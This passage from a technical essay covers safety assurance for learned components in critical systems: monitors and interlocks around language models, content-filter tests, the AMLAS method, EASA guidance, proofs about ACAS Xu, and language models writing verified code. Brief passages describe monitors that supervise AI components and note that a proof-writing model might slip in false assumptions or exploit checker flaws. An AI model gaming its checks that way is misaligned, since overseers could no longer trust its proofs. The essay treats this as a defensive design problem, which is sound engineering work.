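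Having different suppliers is weak evidence that two language models are independent if they were trained on similar text. A language model and a temperature switch have much less in common, because they differ in method, inputs and origin. Bloomfield and Rushby do not count a model's own guardrails, such as training or instructions to refuse dangerous orders, as independent, because these guardrails are part of the component they are supposed to guard.

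### When a monitor can carry the safety claim

A monitor that carries the safety claim needs the full integrity level of the safety function, like the fully qualified part in the car industry's uneven decomposition. Even then, it can do the job only under four conditions:

- **A reachable safe state.** The monitor must be able to bring the plant to safety from wherever the model has taken it. In the English reactor that Leveson describes, leaving the controls as they were may have been harmless on most days, but not just after catalyst had entered.
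- **A checkable safety condition.** A simple device can compare pressure with 3,000 kPa. It cannot determine whether a batch will turn out well.
- **Enough time.** The monitor has to detect the danger and finish acting before the harm occurs.
- **Access to the relevant state.** The monitor needs current readings from a source that the model cannot alter.

Time is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose that the pressure rises by 50 kPa a second after the trip point of 3,000 kPa and that the vessel bursts at 3,500 kPa, so the trip has ten seconds to work. If the transmitter takes one second to respond, the program takes almost no time and the valve takes four seconds to close, the trip finishes with five seconds to spare. If a language model replaces the program and takes six seconds to answer, the valve closes one second after the vessel has burst.

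A guard is harder to check when it has to recognise things to detect danger. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard for a self-driving car has to locate other vehicles, so it usually needs machine learning itself. A factory can sometimes avoid this problem by using a cruder condition, such as a laser scanner that stops a machine whenever anything comes too close, whether or not it is a person. The machine will also stop for cardboard boxes, but the factory doesn't have to assure a neural network.

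Monitors are still uncommon in critical systems, where they would be most useful. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and found limited integration of formal verification and runtime monitoring in all four.

### What a check that reads only the command cannot know

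Filters that flag harmful content in users' requests are a common safeguard for conversational models. They do not meet the last of these conditions, because they receive no information about the plant.

Taukoor and colleagues tested this on 209 commands for a conveyor, a mixing tank, a safety door and a filling station. They grouped the commands by the evidence needed to judge them. Some were open requests to bypass a protection, which a checker can recognize from the wording alone. Others would set a value outside the permitted range, which a checker can detect if it knows the range. The most difficult group depended on an interlock, a rule that forbids an action in certain machine states. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is allowed when a protective light beam is clear and forbidden when somebody's arm interrupts it.

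The researchers gave the text of each command to two content filters, Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3, without any rules or machine readings:

| Commands | Number | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask to bypass a protection | 87 | 53 | 85 |
| Claim unverified approval | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Request an out-of-range value | 35 | 4 | 27 |
| Depend on an interlock | 28 | 0 | 12 |
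| Harmless in normal conditions | 49 | 2 | 26 |

Granite Guardian's apparently better result does not show that it detected the danger in the interlock commands, because it flagged 43 percent of them and 53 percent of the harmless commands (last two rows).

Accuracy scores can hide the same problem. In a separate test, Taukoor and colleagues asked four language models whether to allow each of 50 combinations of a command and a machine state, 33 of which were unsafe. Given only the text, Mistral Small 24B refused every command and scored 33 out of 50, while Mistral 7B allowed every command and scored 17. Neither model distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones, and the larger model scored almost twice as high only because most of the cases were unsafe.

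The test included the 15 pairs of matched cases that no model could reliably tell apart without the machine's readings. With the readings, Mistral Small solved 13 pairs, Qwen 2.5 14B solved 11, Mistral 7B solved four and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. When the researchers swapped the readings within each pair, Mistral Small correctly reversed both answers in 14 pairs, so it was responding to the values themselves.

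Taukoor and colleagues recommend a fixed sequence: translate the order, read the machine's state from a trusted source, check the proposed change against every applicable rule, then allow or deny it. A language model can do the translation, but an ordinary program should do the check, because even the best model in this test made mistakes on two pairs that a few lines of code would handle correctly.

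The state can also change after the check. If the light beam is clear when the program approves the speed and an operator then reaches in, the approval is out of date. The machine's own interlock therefore has to stay active after the order goes through.

The researchers gave the models complete, clearly named and current readings, so the scores with readings may be higher than the models would achieve in a plant where data are late or missing.

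### When limits remove the component's value

Tight limits can make a learned component pointless. If the best temperature for a batch can be anywhere from 40 to 70 °C but the supervisor permits only 54 to 56, the model can only choose between almost identical settings. TR 5469 acknowledges that a component under simple limits may end up mimicking the limiter.

Alhazmi measured this loss in the simulated chemical plant. At first, the model managed the plant for the whole operating period without handing over to an operator. Alhazmi then added a gate that blocked the model whenever a forecast showed that the plant would stay within its bounds without intervention. The model's share of the period fell to 41 percent. Ordinary alarm-response rules had avoided shutdowns as well as the models did, so the models added little protection against shutdowns that the gate could remove.

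The programs that screened the model's proposals interfered very little by comparison. Across 468 decisions, they rejected three proposals, all for changes that were slightly too large. That is encouraging, but three minor rejections are little evidence of how well the programs would stop a seriously wrong proposal.

Evidence from robotics also suggests that the loss in performance from adding safeguards can be moderate. In Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, a project for Hitachi, a simulated robot arm learned by trial and error to move a workpiece while avoiding a person who entered its workspace. The engineers surrounded the learned planner with measures for self-protection, self-monitoring and self-checking, which they call an AI Safety Envelope. Over 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure increased the share of runs that ended safely, and combining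 them all worked better than using any one alone. However, the arm completed its task in fewer runs because the envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely by itself.

Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable. However, it describes the results without giving the rates, so readers cannot tell whether the envelope prevented half of the collisions or 99 percent of them, and they cannot derive an integrity level.

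Designers can make limits less restrictive by setting them where harm begins rather than where performance is best. The tank's range of 20 to 85 °C, for example, leaves the model plenty of room to operate. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the complaint that guards intervene crudely. Designers can address this by adding milder responses than a full stop. Nuclear plants put a limitation system between normal control and emergency shutdown, so a small deviation need not stop the reactor. In *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a simulation package for robots that work with people, the default protection stops the robot before any collision. This prevents the robot from handing over an object, so another mode slows it down instead.

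In a conventional Simplex design, the safety layer only monitors the learned layer and intervenes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proposes that the two layers exchange information in both directions. This improves performance and preserves the formal guarantees, but only under stated assumptions about each direction. Information passed from the learned layer to the safety layer needs particular care because it could give both layers a common cause of failure.

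### Tasks without a safe state

Some equipment, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot simply stop. Resin, for example, may harden in a mixing tank if the stirrer halts. A safe state for such equipment can keep the necessary functions running. For the resin, the heater could be off while the stirrer still turns. In flight, a verified controller can take over and keep the aircraft level.

A backup that has to keep working costs more than one that cuts the power. A spring can close a feed valve without electricity, but the stirrer needs a motor, a power supply and a controller that all keep running. Failures of these parts count towards the safety target for as long as the plant depends on them.

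The objection is strongest when the backup would need the same ability as the component it replaces. If a self-driving car's perception fails in fast traffic, the car still has to find a way to the roadside, and braking hard in its lane may cause a collision. Designers can give the backup separate sensors and a much easier task, such as slowing down while staying in the lane. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems like this require some trust in learned components, even with guards around them. If nobody can build a fallback without machine learning, developers have to show that a learned component meets part of the integrity requirement.

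## Narrow learned components and how they are assured

Developers have the best chance of showing this for a component with one narrow job. A network that only has to find stop signs can fail in a few known ways, and its developers can describe most of what its camera will see. Five features of such a component each make a particular kind of evidence possible:

| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Bounded operating conditions | Tests in each listed condition, and a monitor that detects when the car has left them |
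| An exact definition of error | Counts of missed signs and false detections |
| Traceable training data | A search for missing cases before release, and for the cause of a failure afterwards |
| A frozen model | Test results that still apply after months of use |
| Predictable timing | Measurements showing that the answer arrives before the deadline |

A typical image network does the same multiplications for every picture, so engineers can measure its running time on the intended computer and add a margin. A conversational model generates its answer piece by piece, so its running time grows with the length of the answer.

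Some of these features don't require a narrow task. A plant can also freeze an open-weight language model, but it still can't trace the model's training data or list its possible errors. A narrow component can lose these advantages if its supplier keeps retraining it or its owner installs it somewhere new.

### From a missed stop sign to a safety case

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case for a learned component during its development. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through them for a hypothetical car that has to obey stop signs. Both papers mainly cover networks trained on labelled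 examples, not language models.

The scoping stage starts from the hazard, a car driving into a junction because it missed a sign. Analysts decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful driver, and take into account how many signs the car will pass. The camera takes many pictures of each sign, so they can then work out how many of those pictures the detector has to get right. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements, none of which mentions machine learning:

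- Detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of pictures taken within 80 metres of it.
- Report a sign that doesn't exist in fewer than 1 percent of pictures.
- Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

With a one-second delay and gentle braking at 3 m/s², a car travelling at up to about 69 km/h can stop within the 80 metres, so faster roads need a longer range.

Testers have to apply the 95 percent figure to each sign separately. If they pool the pictures of all signs, a detector that finds 19 of every 20 signs in all their pictures but always misses the twentieth will pass, although the car would drive past one stop sign in 20.

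The limit on false detections would still allow almost 18 a minute from a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, so the car shouldn't brake because of a single picture. If it waits for three detections in a row, and the errors are independent, it will brake for no reason about once every nine hours. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign can fool the detector in every picture, so waiting for three detections doesn't prevent that error.

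### Turning the requirement into something a network can learn

In the next stage, developers restate these requirements in terms they can measure on a network. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, warn that traditional ways of writing safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning, and the stop-sign example shows why.

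A detector draws a box around each object it finds. Paterson and colleagues require their sign detector to have a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes overlap the correct ones. Elsewhere they advise against using a single number as a safety threshold, and this example supports their advice because the combined score doesn't show which of the three is weak.

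Suppose the car estimates its distance from a sign by how large the sign appears. If the detector draws the box 10 percent too wide and too tall, a sign 80 metres away will seem to be about 73 metres away. That 7-metre error is about six times the permitted 1.2 metres, yet the correct box still fills 83 percent of the drawn one, which would count as a success under many scoring schemes. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to justify the threshold by calculating real distances from the images, which would expose the problem.

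The score must also hold across a range of conditions. The list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some cannot occur.

### Data, training and verification

The developers then use the list of conditions to set requirements for the data. Under AMLAS, the data must be relevant to where the car will drive, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign, and complete. In the example, the car is for British roads but the pictures come from Germany, so the developers remove pictures of signs that Britain does not use. They also find too few pictures taken in heavy rain and add artificial ones.

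Completeness is the hardest of these to achieve. Supporting a 1 percent miss rate separately for each of the 1,728 combinations would take 299 pictures without a miss per combination, or more than half a million in total. A few dozen pictures could include every *pair* of conditions, but might not include fog, low light and a partly hidden sign together, which Paterson and colleagues single out as an especially difficult combination.

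During training, the developers record each decision and its reasons. They usually produce several networks that meet the requirements, and have to choose between one that misses fewer signs and one that raises fewer false alarms. To save time, they may start from a network trained for a driverless truck. This is sensible, but unless they also have the data used to train that network, it weakens the claim that the training data are traceable.

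Verification uses new pictures that the developers must not have seen. The testers deliberately include many difficult ones, so they have to reweight the results to estimate the error rate on the road.

Where possible, the testers add a mathematical proof. For example, they can represent fog by blending each pixel with white, with a number ε setting the fog's thickness. A proof tool can then show that a network classifies a given picture correctly for every value of ε up to some limit, not just the values tested. The guarantee covers only that picture and that formula for fog, not a picture of another sign or real fog that is thicker in the distance.

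### Deployment and the car standard

The finished network often has to run on a smaller computer than the one used in training. Developers shrink the network by storing its parameters less precisely, which can change its answers, so under AMLAS they must repeat verification tests on the final hardware and after every later update.

Monitoring continues after release. A detector's output does not show which signs it missed, so the car needs another source of information, such as a map of known stop signs. People also have to watch for hazards that the original analysis left out. Paterson and colleagues report one such hazard in a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, which could correctly identify cancer in a sample while marking too little of the affected tissue. The developers returned to the hazard analysis after discovering this.

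Other teams have used AMLAS for emergency braking, wildfire alerts and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. These applications are evidence that engineers can follow the method, but not that the resulting systems have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues say that precise safety metrics and suitable monitoring are still open problems.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for cars, sets out much the same process. The steps are, in order, safety requirements, choice of technology, data, verification and validation, safety analysis, and measures during operation. An assurance argument connects the evidence. The dataset has its own life cycle, which includes safety analysis and maintenance. After release, developers collect field data, assess new risks and, if they retrain the model, validate and approve it again.

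Neither method identifies the car's hazards. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as input, and ISO leaves hazard analysis to the wider engineering of the vehicle. Even a perfect safety case for the stop-sign detector therefore can't make up for a failure to notice that the car must also obey police officers.

In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) recommend ISO/PAS 8800 as an interim measure outside the car industry, because little of its content is specific to cars. They also expect the time between software changes to shrink from years to months or even weeks. A team that takes six months to collect its evidence would then have to automate much of the process or update its model less often.

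### What European aviation guidance admits

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, sorts AI by its relationship with the person using it. EASA (2026) describes four levels, shown here with illustrative examples:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts recordings of past flights |
| 1 | Assists a person | Suggests a turn to the pilot |
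| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Makes the turn while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Turns a drone that nobody is watching |

These levels do not measure danger, since bad advice at Level 1 can cause a collision if the pilot follows it. EASA therefore bases the amount of evidence it requires on the safety risk and on how far people rely on the system. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

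EASA published guidance on machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper. The guidance calls for a declared operational domain, suitable data, and evidence that the model generalises to new inputs and withstands disturbances. In November 2025, the agency proposed its first detailed rules, which cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. The comment period had closed by September 2026, but the agency had not yet responded (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

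Level 3 is at an earlier stage. EASA's draft third issue of the concept paper, released in June (EASA, 2026), explores Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. A company that wants to put a narrow network in an aircraft can use the guidance to plan its evidence, but has no settled rules to comply with yet.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to "black box" systems whose processing nobody can follow. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the association argues that the label "AI" does not justify a lower level of understanding or control. Taken literally, this position would exclude most large image networks, however well they performed in tests.

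### Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks

Much smaller networks can come closer to meeting that demand. The best-known examples are the prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system gives one of five instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated a score for each instruction in a very large number of situations, and the resulting table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and together the networks take up less than three megabytes.

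Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has six layers of 50 units, with 13,305 parameters in total. The table supplies the right score for every situation it lists, which is an unusual advantage. Testers of a stop-sign detector have no such table for all the pictures a camera might take.

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried to prove ten properties of these networks. One was that a network never chooses "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated ranges, including those nobody tested.

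The search is possible because each unit follows a simple rule: it passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Once the program assumes which units are on, the rest of the network is a set of linear equations that a standard solver can check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the program has to avoid examining most of them.

Many newer tools begin with rough bounds. Suppose a small network calculates

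*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1.

Each part can be as large as 1, so a tool that bounds them separately can prove only that *y* is at most 2. If it splits the problem at *x* = 0, only one part can be above zero in each half, so it can prove that *y* is at most 1. Proving that *y* stays below 1.5 therefore takes one split, but a proof for a large network may need millions.

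Reluplex proved the rule about approaching aircraft for all 42 networks tested, although some of the other proofs took many hours. It also found an error in one network. When the other aircraft was far above or below and the drone was already making a weak left turn, the network should have continued or ended the turn, but for some inputs it produced a different command.

Proof tools have improved greatly since then. The best ones now solve the standard ACAS Xu problems within a couple of minutes each. Researchers have also applied them to image networks with more than 100 million parameters, but the proofs for networks of that size cover only tiny changes to particular pictures. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still judged that these methods did not scale to many of the networks used in industry. Faster computers will help, but Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete,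 so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

The ten properties concern single decisions, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them, so even a proved property may not be the one that matters most. In 2022, Bak and Tran analysed the networks together with the motion of the two aircraft. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every instruction and an intruder that flies in a straight line, they found situations in which the aircraft collided.

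### Reading a certificate for a learned detector

Suppose a camera that uses a neural network to detect people is certified to performance level d. The certificate might cover the camera's electronics, the software that runs the network, or the whole function of stopping a machine when someone comes near. Only a certificate for the whole function implies that an assessor accepted an argument about the network's failures to detect people.

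Testing alone could hardly supply that argument. Level d allows at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. If people enter the danger zone ten times an hour, the function may miss at most one entry in 10 million. Showing this by testing would take about 30 million entries without a miss. The manufacturer therefore needs another basis for the claim, such as a conventional sensor that monitors the same area.

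The buyer can ask the manufacturer what level the product would reach with the network switched off. If it would still reach level d, the network may make the machine more productive by ignoring cardboard boxes, but the certificate is not evidence that the network reliably finds people. The buyer then has to check that the network cannot override the other sensor.

### What a narrow task does not solve

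Developers' lists of conditions can include fog and rain but will omit any that nobody has thought of. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text of TR 5469 adds that collecting more data from ordinary use can make a model worse at handling rare situations that are real and dangerous, because common situations come to dominate the data. If a fleet collects a million ordinary pictures for every picture of a sign buried in snow, its developers have to give the snow pictures extra weight in training, or they will have little effect on the model.

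Conditions also change after release. A town may introduce a new sign design, or a camera lens may become scratched. Developers can retrain a frozen network for the new conditions, but they then have to test it again.

A deliberate attack can also fool a network with a narrow task. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The network they targeted misread the sign in 84.8 percent of the video frames, though a person would have recognised it at once. Random tests of clean and dirty signs would probably never have included that arrangement of stickers.

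A network with a simple output can still perform a complex calculation. A stop sign detector has only two possible answers, far fewer than a conversational model, but a typical one uses millions of parameters to choose between them. Engineers can check the ACAS Xu networks far more thoroughly because those networks are small and take only five numbers as input. A narrow image network depends mainly on testing, so it may qualify for technology class II but is unlikely to qualify for class I.

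### Whether a broad model copes better with unusual cases

The best argument against narrow components is that they may fail in the situations where protection matters most. A network trained on 50,000 pictures of clean signs may have had no examples of signs covered in snow, held by road workers or painted on the back of a bus, while the training data for a model that learned from the whole internet probably included all three.

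Image recognition provides good evidence for this. In 2021, OpenAI compared CLIP, a broad model trained on 400 million captioned images, with a conventional network trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Both identified 76.2 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP got 60.2 percent right and the conventional network 25.2 percent. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions, CLIP got 72.3 percent right and the conventional network 32.6 percent.

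The advantage seems to come from the variety of the training data, as Fang and colleagues concluded in 2022 after testing several other explanations, including the captions. If they are right, developers can give a narrow component some of the same advantage by collecting more varied examples of its task. Wortsman and colleagues found in the same year that training CLIP further on one task improved its accuracy on that task but could reduce its advantage on unusual images. Averaging the parameters from before and after the extra training recovered much of the lost advantage.

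Which model is safer also depends on how common the unusual cases are. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models miss signs at these rates:

| | Ordinary signs | Unusual signs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | 0.1 percent | 50 percent |
| Broad model | 0.5 percent | 10 percent |

If one sign in 1,000 is unusual, the narrow model misses about 0.15 percent of all signs and the broad one 0.51 percent. If one in 50 is unusual, the narrow model misses about 1.1 percent and the broad one 0.7 percent. The broad model becomes the better choice once just under 1 percent of signs are unusual. Before release, developers may not know whether the share of unusual signs is above or below that threshold.

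A safety case needs evidence as well as good performance, and that evidence is harder to collect for a broad model whose training data and version the developer does not control. CLIP got four in ten sketches wrong, so a broad model can do much better than a narrow one on unusual inputs and still fail far more often than SIL 1 allows. Today's broad models are much stronger than CLIP, so developers should repeat the comparison on their own task rather than assume either result.

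Developers can also use a broad model without putting it in the car. It could search millions of recorded pictures for unusual road signs, which people then label and add to the training data. Another option is the "teacher-student model", in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists this among the methods for fitting a model to its target computer. The small network can copy the larger one's mistakes, so it needs the same independent verification as any other network.

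## Verified software, and general models as the tools that write it

A general model can also write a verified component and its proof, and a small, conventional program then checks the proof. The model may make many mistakes along the way, but they don't matter if the final proof is valid.

### A proof about a valve interlock

Suppose the reactor has an interlock that closes the feed valve when the pressure is too high and keeps it closed until an operator presses a reset button. In each processing cycle, the program reads the pressure *p* in kPa and updates the interlock's state:

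tripped now = (*p* > 3,000) or (tripped before and not reset)

The program opens the valve only if the control system signals for feed and the interlock has not tripped. The engineers want to prove that whenever the measured pressure exceeds 3,000 kPa, the program commands the valve closed in the same cycle.

If *p* is above 3,000, the first bracket is true, so the interlock trips regardless of what happened before or whether anyone is pressing reset. The program never opens the valve while the interlock is tripped, so it commands the valve closed. This proof covers every reading and every possible history.

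Now suppose the programmer misplaces a bracket:

tripped now = (*p* > 3,000 or tripped before) and not reset

Ordinary tests would probably pass, but if the reset button jams, the interlock will not trip at any pressure. The proof fails at its first step because high pressure no longer guarantees a trip. The programmer can then see which case is missing.

Engineers write these arguments in a proof assistant such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle. A small core of the software, called the kernel, checks every step.

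### What the proof leaves open

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) gives three reasons security proofs fail: the logic is wrong, the assumptions are unrealistic, or the property doesn't mean what people thought. A proof checker largely rules out errors in the logic. The interlock's engineers still have to get the assumptions and the property right.

A program that never opens the valve satisfies the property, so the engineers need a second one, that the valve opens on request when the pressure is normal. The property also concerns only the *measured* pressure. If a technician installs a transmitter that reports in pounds per square inch, a true pressure of 3,000 kPa reads as 435, and the interlock won't act until the true pressure reaches about 20,700 kPa. A broken wire that reads as zero would also leave the valve open. The engineers can require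 the program to treat implausible readings as high pressure, and prove that it does, but only if they anticipate such faults.

A formal statement can also differ from what its authors say they proved. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13 percent, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. A proof checker can't catch this because it compares the proof only with the formal statement.

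The proof also assumes that the hardware works, so it does not lower the failure probabilities of the transmitter, controller and valve in the reactor trip's budget. It does give engineers a better reason to leave programming errors out of the sum.

The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can introduce errors into a proved program. One remedy is to prove the compiler correct. In 2011, Yang, Chen and colleagues fed random programs to C compilers and found errors in all the ordinary ones. They also tested CompCert, a largely verified compiler, for about six processor-years and found no errors in the parts that had been proved correct. The other remedy is to prove the property directly for the machine instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor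 family in most PCs.

Timing needs separate evidence. "In the same cycle" is no protection if a cycle can take a minute.

### What verification cost for seL4

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel that keeps the other programs on a computer separate from one another. Its developers proved functional correctness, meaning that the code always behaves as its specification describes. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was written by hand and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line of code.

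Klein and colleagues put the proof of functional correctness at 20 person-years. The whole project, including design and documentation, took about 25 person-years. According to 2009 slides from NICTA, the Australian institute where the team worked, the first C version took two weeks to write and two months to test and debug. Testing found 16 bugs, and verification found another 460.

About 150 of those 460 were in the specification. People found them by reasoning about the specification in detail and reconciling it with the design and the code. That process would not expose an error present in all three, such as a pressure limit copied from the wrong data sheet.

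seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the kernel's developers still take on trust, including about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and the hardware itself. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or behave correctly. On some processors, the compiler no longer has to be trusted because an automatic tool verifies its output. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions first.

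In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, finished verifying the RISC-V version of the kernel that runs critical and less critical software on the same computer. In August it completed the proof that the standard kernel isolates programs from each other on 64-bit Arm. A car maker would want this kind of evidence before putting a cabin assistant on the same computer as the braking software.

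### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem and started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed random inputs to a library and check for crashes.

Unlike a fuzz test, which tries a sample of inputs, a proof covers every input up to some limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 test programs end normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB. There are about 10 to the power of 154 million such inputs, so no amount of testing could have covered them all. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the work took a few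 weeks.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The same report puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or 600,000 for a test program of 18,000 machine instructions. The proof for that one program is three times as long as the original seL4 proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines. Nobody will read that many lines, but they don't need to be read as long as people read the properties and the description of the computer on which the proofs rest.

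The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers only what each test program calls. A library function that no test reaches could still crash.
- It assumes one thread of execution, a fixed memory budget, no separately loaded libraries, and a processor and Linux system that behave as the proof describes them.
- It applies to the version compiled for RISC-V. The same source code compiled for an x86 controller is a different set of instructions and needs its own proof.
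- It excludes crashes, not wrong answers. An interlock program that always leaves the valve open never crashes.

The test programs also take one input and stop, whereas a reactor interlock runs for years, so an engineer would have to state the interlock's property for an endless series of readings. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, so the method does not yet work on everything.

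Claude did prove some stronger properties in the same project. One proof shows that an interpreter for part of Python follows a written description of how the language behaves. To compare the interpreter with real Python, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and OpenNET reports that the remaining differences, up to about 850, were all known special cases. A plant would likewise need tests and inspections to check that the interlock's specification matches the reactor.

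The few weeks for 123 libraries and the 20 person-years for seL4 are not directly comparable, because seL4's proof covers everything the kernel does, while most of Claude's proofs rule out only crashes. A fairer comparison comes from Category Labs, a blockchain company whose engineers spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that every transaction their system accepts can pay its fee. The company would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95 percent of that proof. That is an expectation, not a measurement, but it concerns a proof of one specific, useful property, which is the kind of proof the interlock would need.

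As proofs become easier to produce, specification takes up more of the remaining work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Both work for a verification company that sells help with these tasks, but the mismatched OpenAI files support their point.

### A model that is absent in operation

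Engineers at the plant could divide the work like this:

1. They write the interlock's properties from the hazard analysis and store them where the model can't change them.
2. The model writes the program and the proof.
3. The proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. After a rejection, the model tries again.
4. The engineers compile, test and install the program. The model has no connection to the plant.

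If the model produces a valid proof only once in 20 attempts, the engineers need 20 attempts on average, which takes time and computing power. A model that got only one order in 20 right would be useless for operating the reactor. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because invented nonsense does no harm if the checker rejects it.

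This arrangement also removes the problem of silent updates. If the supplier replaces the model after the engineers install the interlock, the program and its proof do not change.

The engineers still have to protect the list of assumptions and the checker. A model can make a proof easy by adding the assumption that pressure never exceeds 3,000 kPa. Proof assistants can print every assumption that a proof uses, so the engineers can compare the printout with a list they have approved. A model that makes thousands of attempts may also find a flaw in the checker that no human author would have encountered. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker helps guard against this and takes little effort.

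Missing parts in a verification are harder to notice than extra assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation examined the verification of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces evidence that another program ran correctly. The verification had established strong properties for some parts of the software, but beyond its documented limits it also had gaps that had only recently been discovered.

This model is at usage level B1, or at B2 if the program it writes cannot make safety decisions automatically. Read strictly, TR 5469 would rule out a class III model at either level, even if every property of the program were validly proven. That makes little sense, because the program is in class I. Engineers can read it, test it and check its proof under existing standards.

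### Tool qualification

Standards bodies faced a similar question long ago with compilers, which are also too complex for most users to verify. IEC 61508 sorts development tools into three classes by the damage an error in the tool could do:

| Class | Effect of an error in the tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot reach the executable program | Text editor |
| T2 | Can leave a defect undetected but cannot create one | Static analysis tool |
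| T3 | Can create a defect in the executable program | Compiler |

For a T3 tool, developers need evidence that the tool meets its specification. Without it, they need effective measures against the faults the tool may introduce.

The car standard, ISO 26262, classifies a tool by whether a malfunction could make it introduce or miss an error, and by how likely the developers are to notice. If it could do neither, or if they would very probably notice, the tool gets confidence level 1 and needs no qualification. A medium chance of noticing gives level 2, and a lower one gives level 3.

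Under the aircraft standard, DO-178C, a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The five tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool that writes code for the most critical software needs TQL-1 if nobody checks the code. A tool that can fail only by missing an error normally needs TQL-5.

All three schemes require less of a tool when something else reliably catches its errors. A language model that writes the interlock is a T3 tool, and it has no specification that anyone could show it meets. The checked proof can serve as the measure against its faults. In a car, the same check would justify confidence level 1. In an aircraft, the model would need no qualification as long as the developers carried out every required verification activity on its output. Safety would then depend more on the proof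 checker, which belongs in T2 because a flaw in it could leave an error in the program undetected but could not introduce one.

This relief applies only to what has been proved. If the model proves only that the interlock never crashes, the interlock's developers still need to test whether the valve closes. Letting the same model write those tests is risky, because the same misreading of the specification could appear in both the program and the tests.

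### Hazard analysis and safety cases

The IEC tool classes oddly place a model that drafts a hazard analysis in T1, alongside text editors, because it supports requirements work without generating code. Yet if the draft omits a solvent that gives off toxic vapour, the plant will have no safety function for that hazard, and no later proof will cover it. ISO 26262 handles this better because its tool confidence levels take into account how likely people are to notice an error. They may well miss an omission, which points to a confidence level of 2 or 3.

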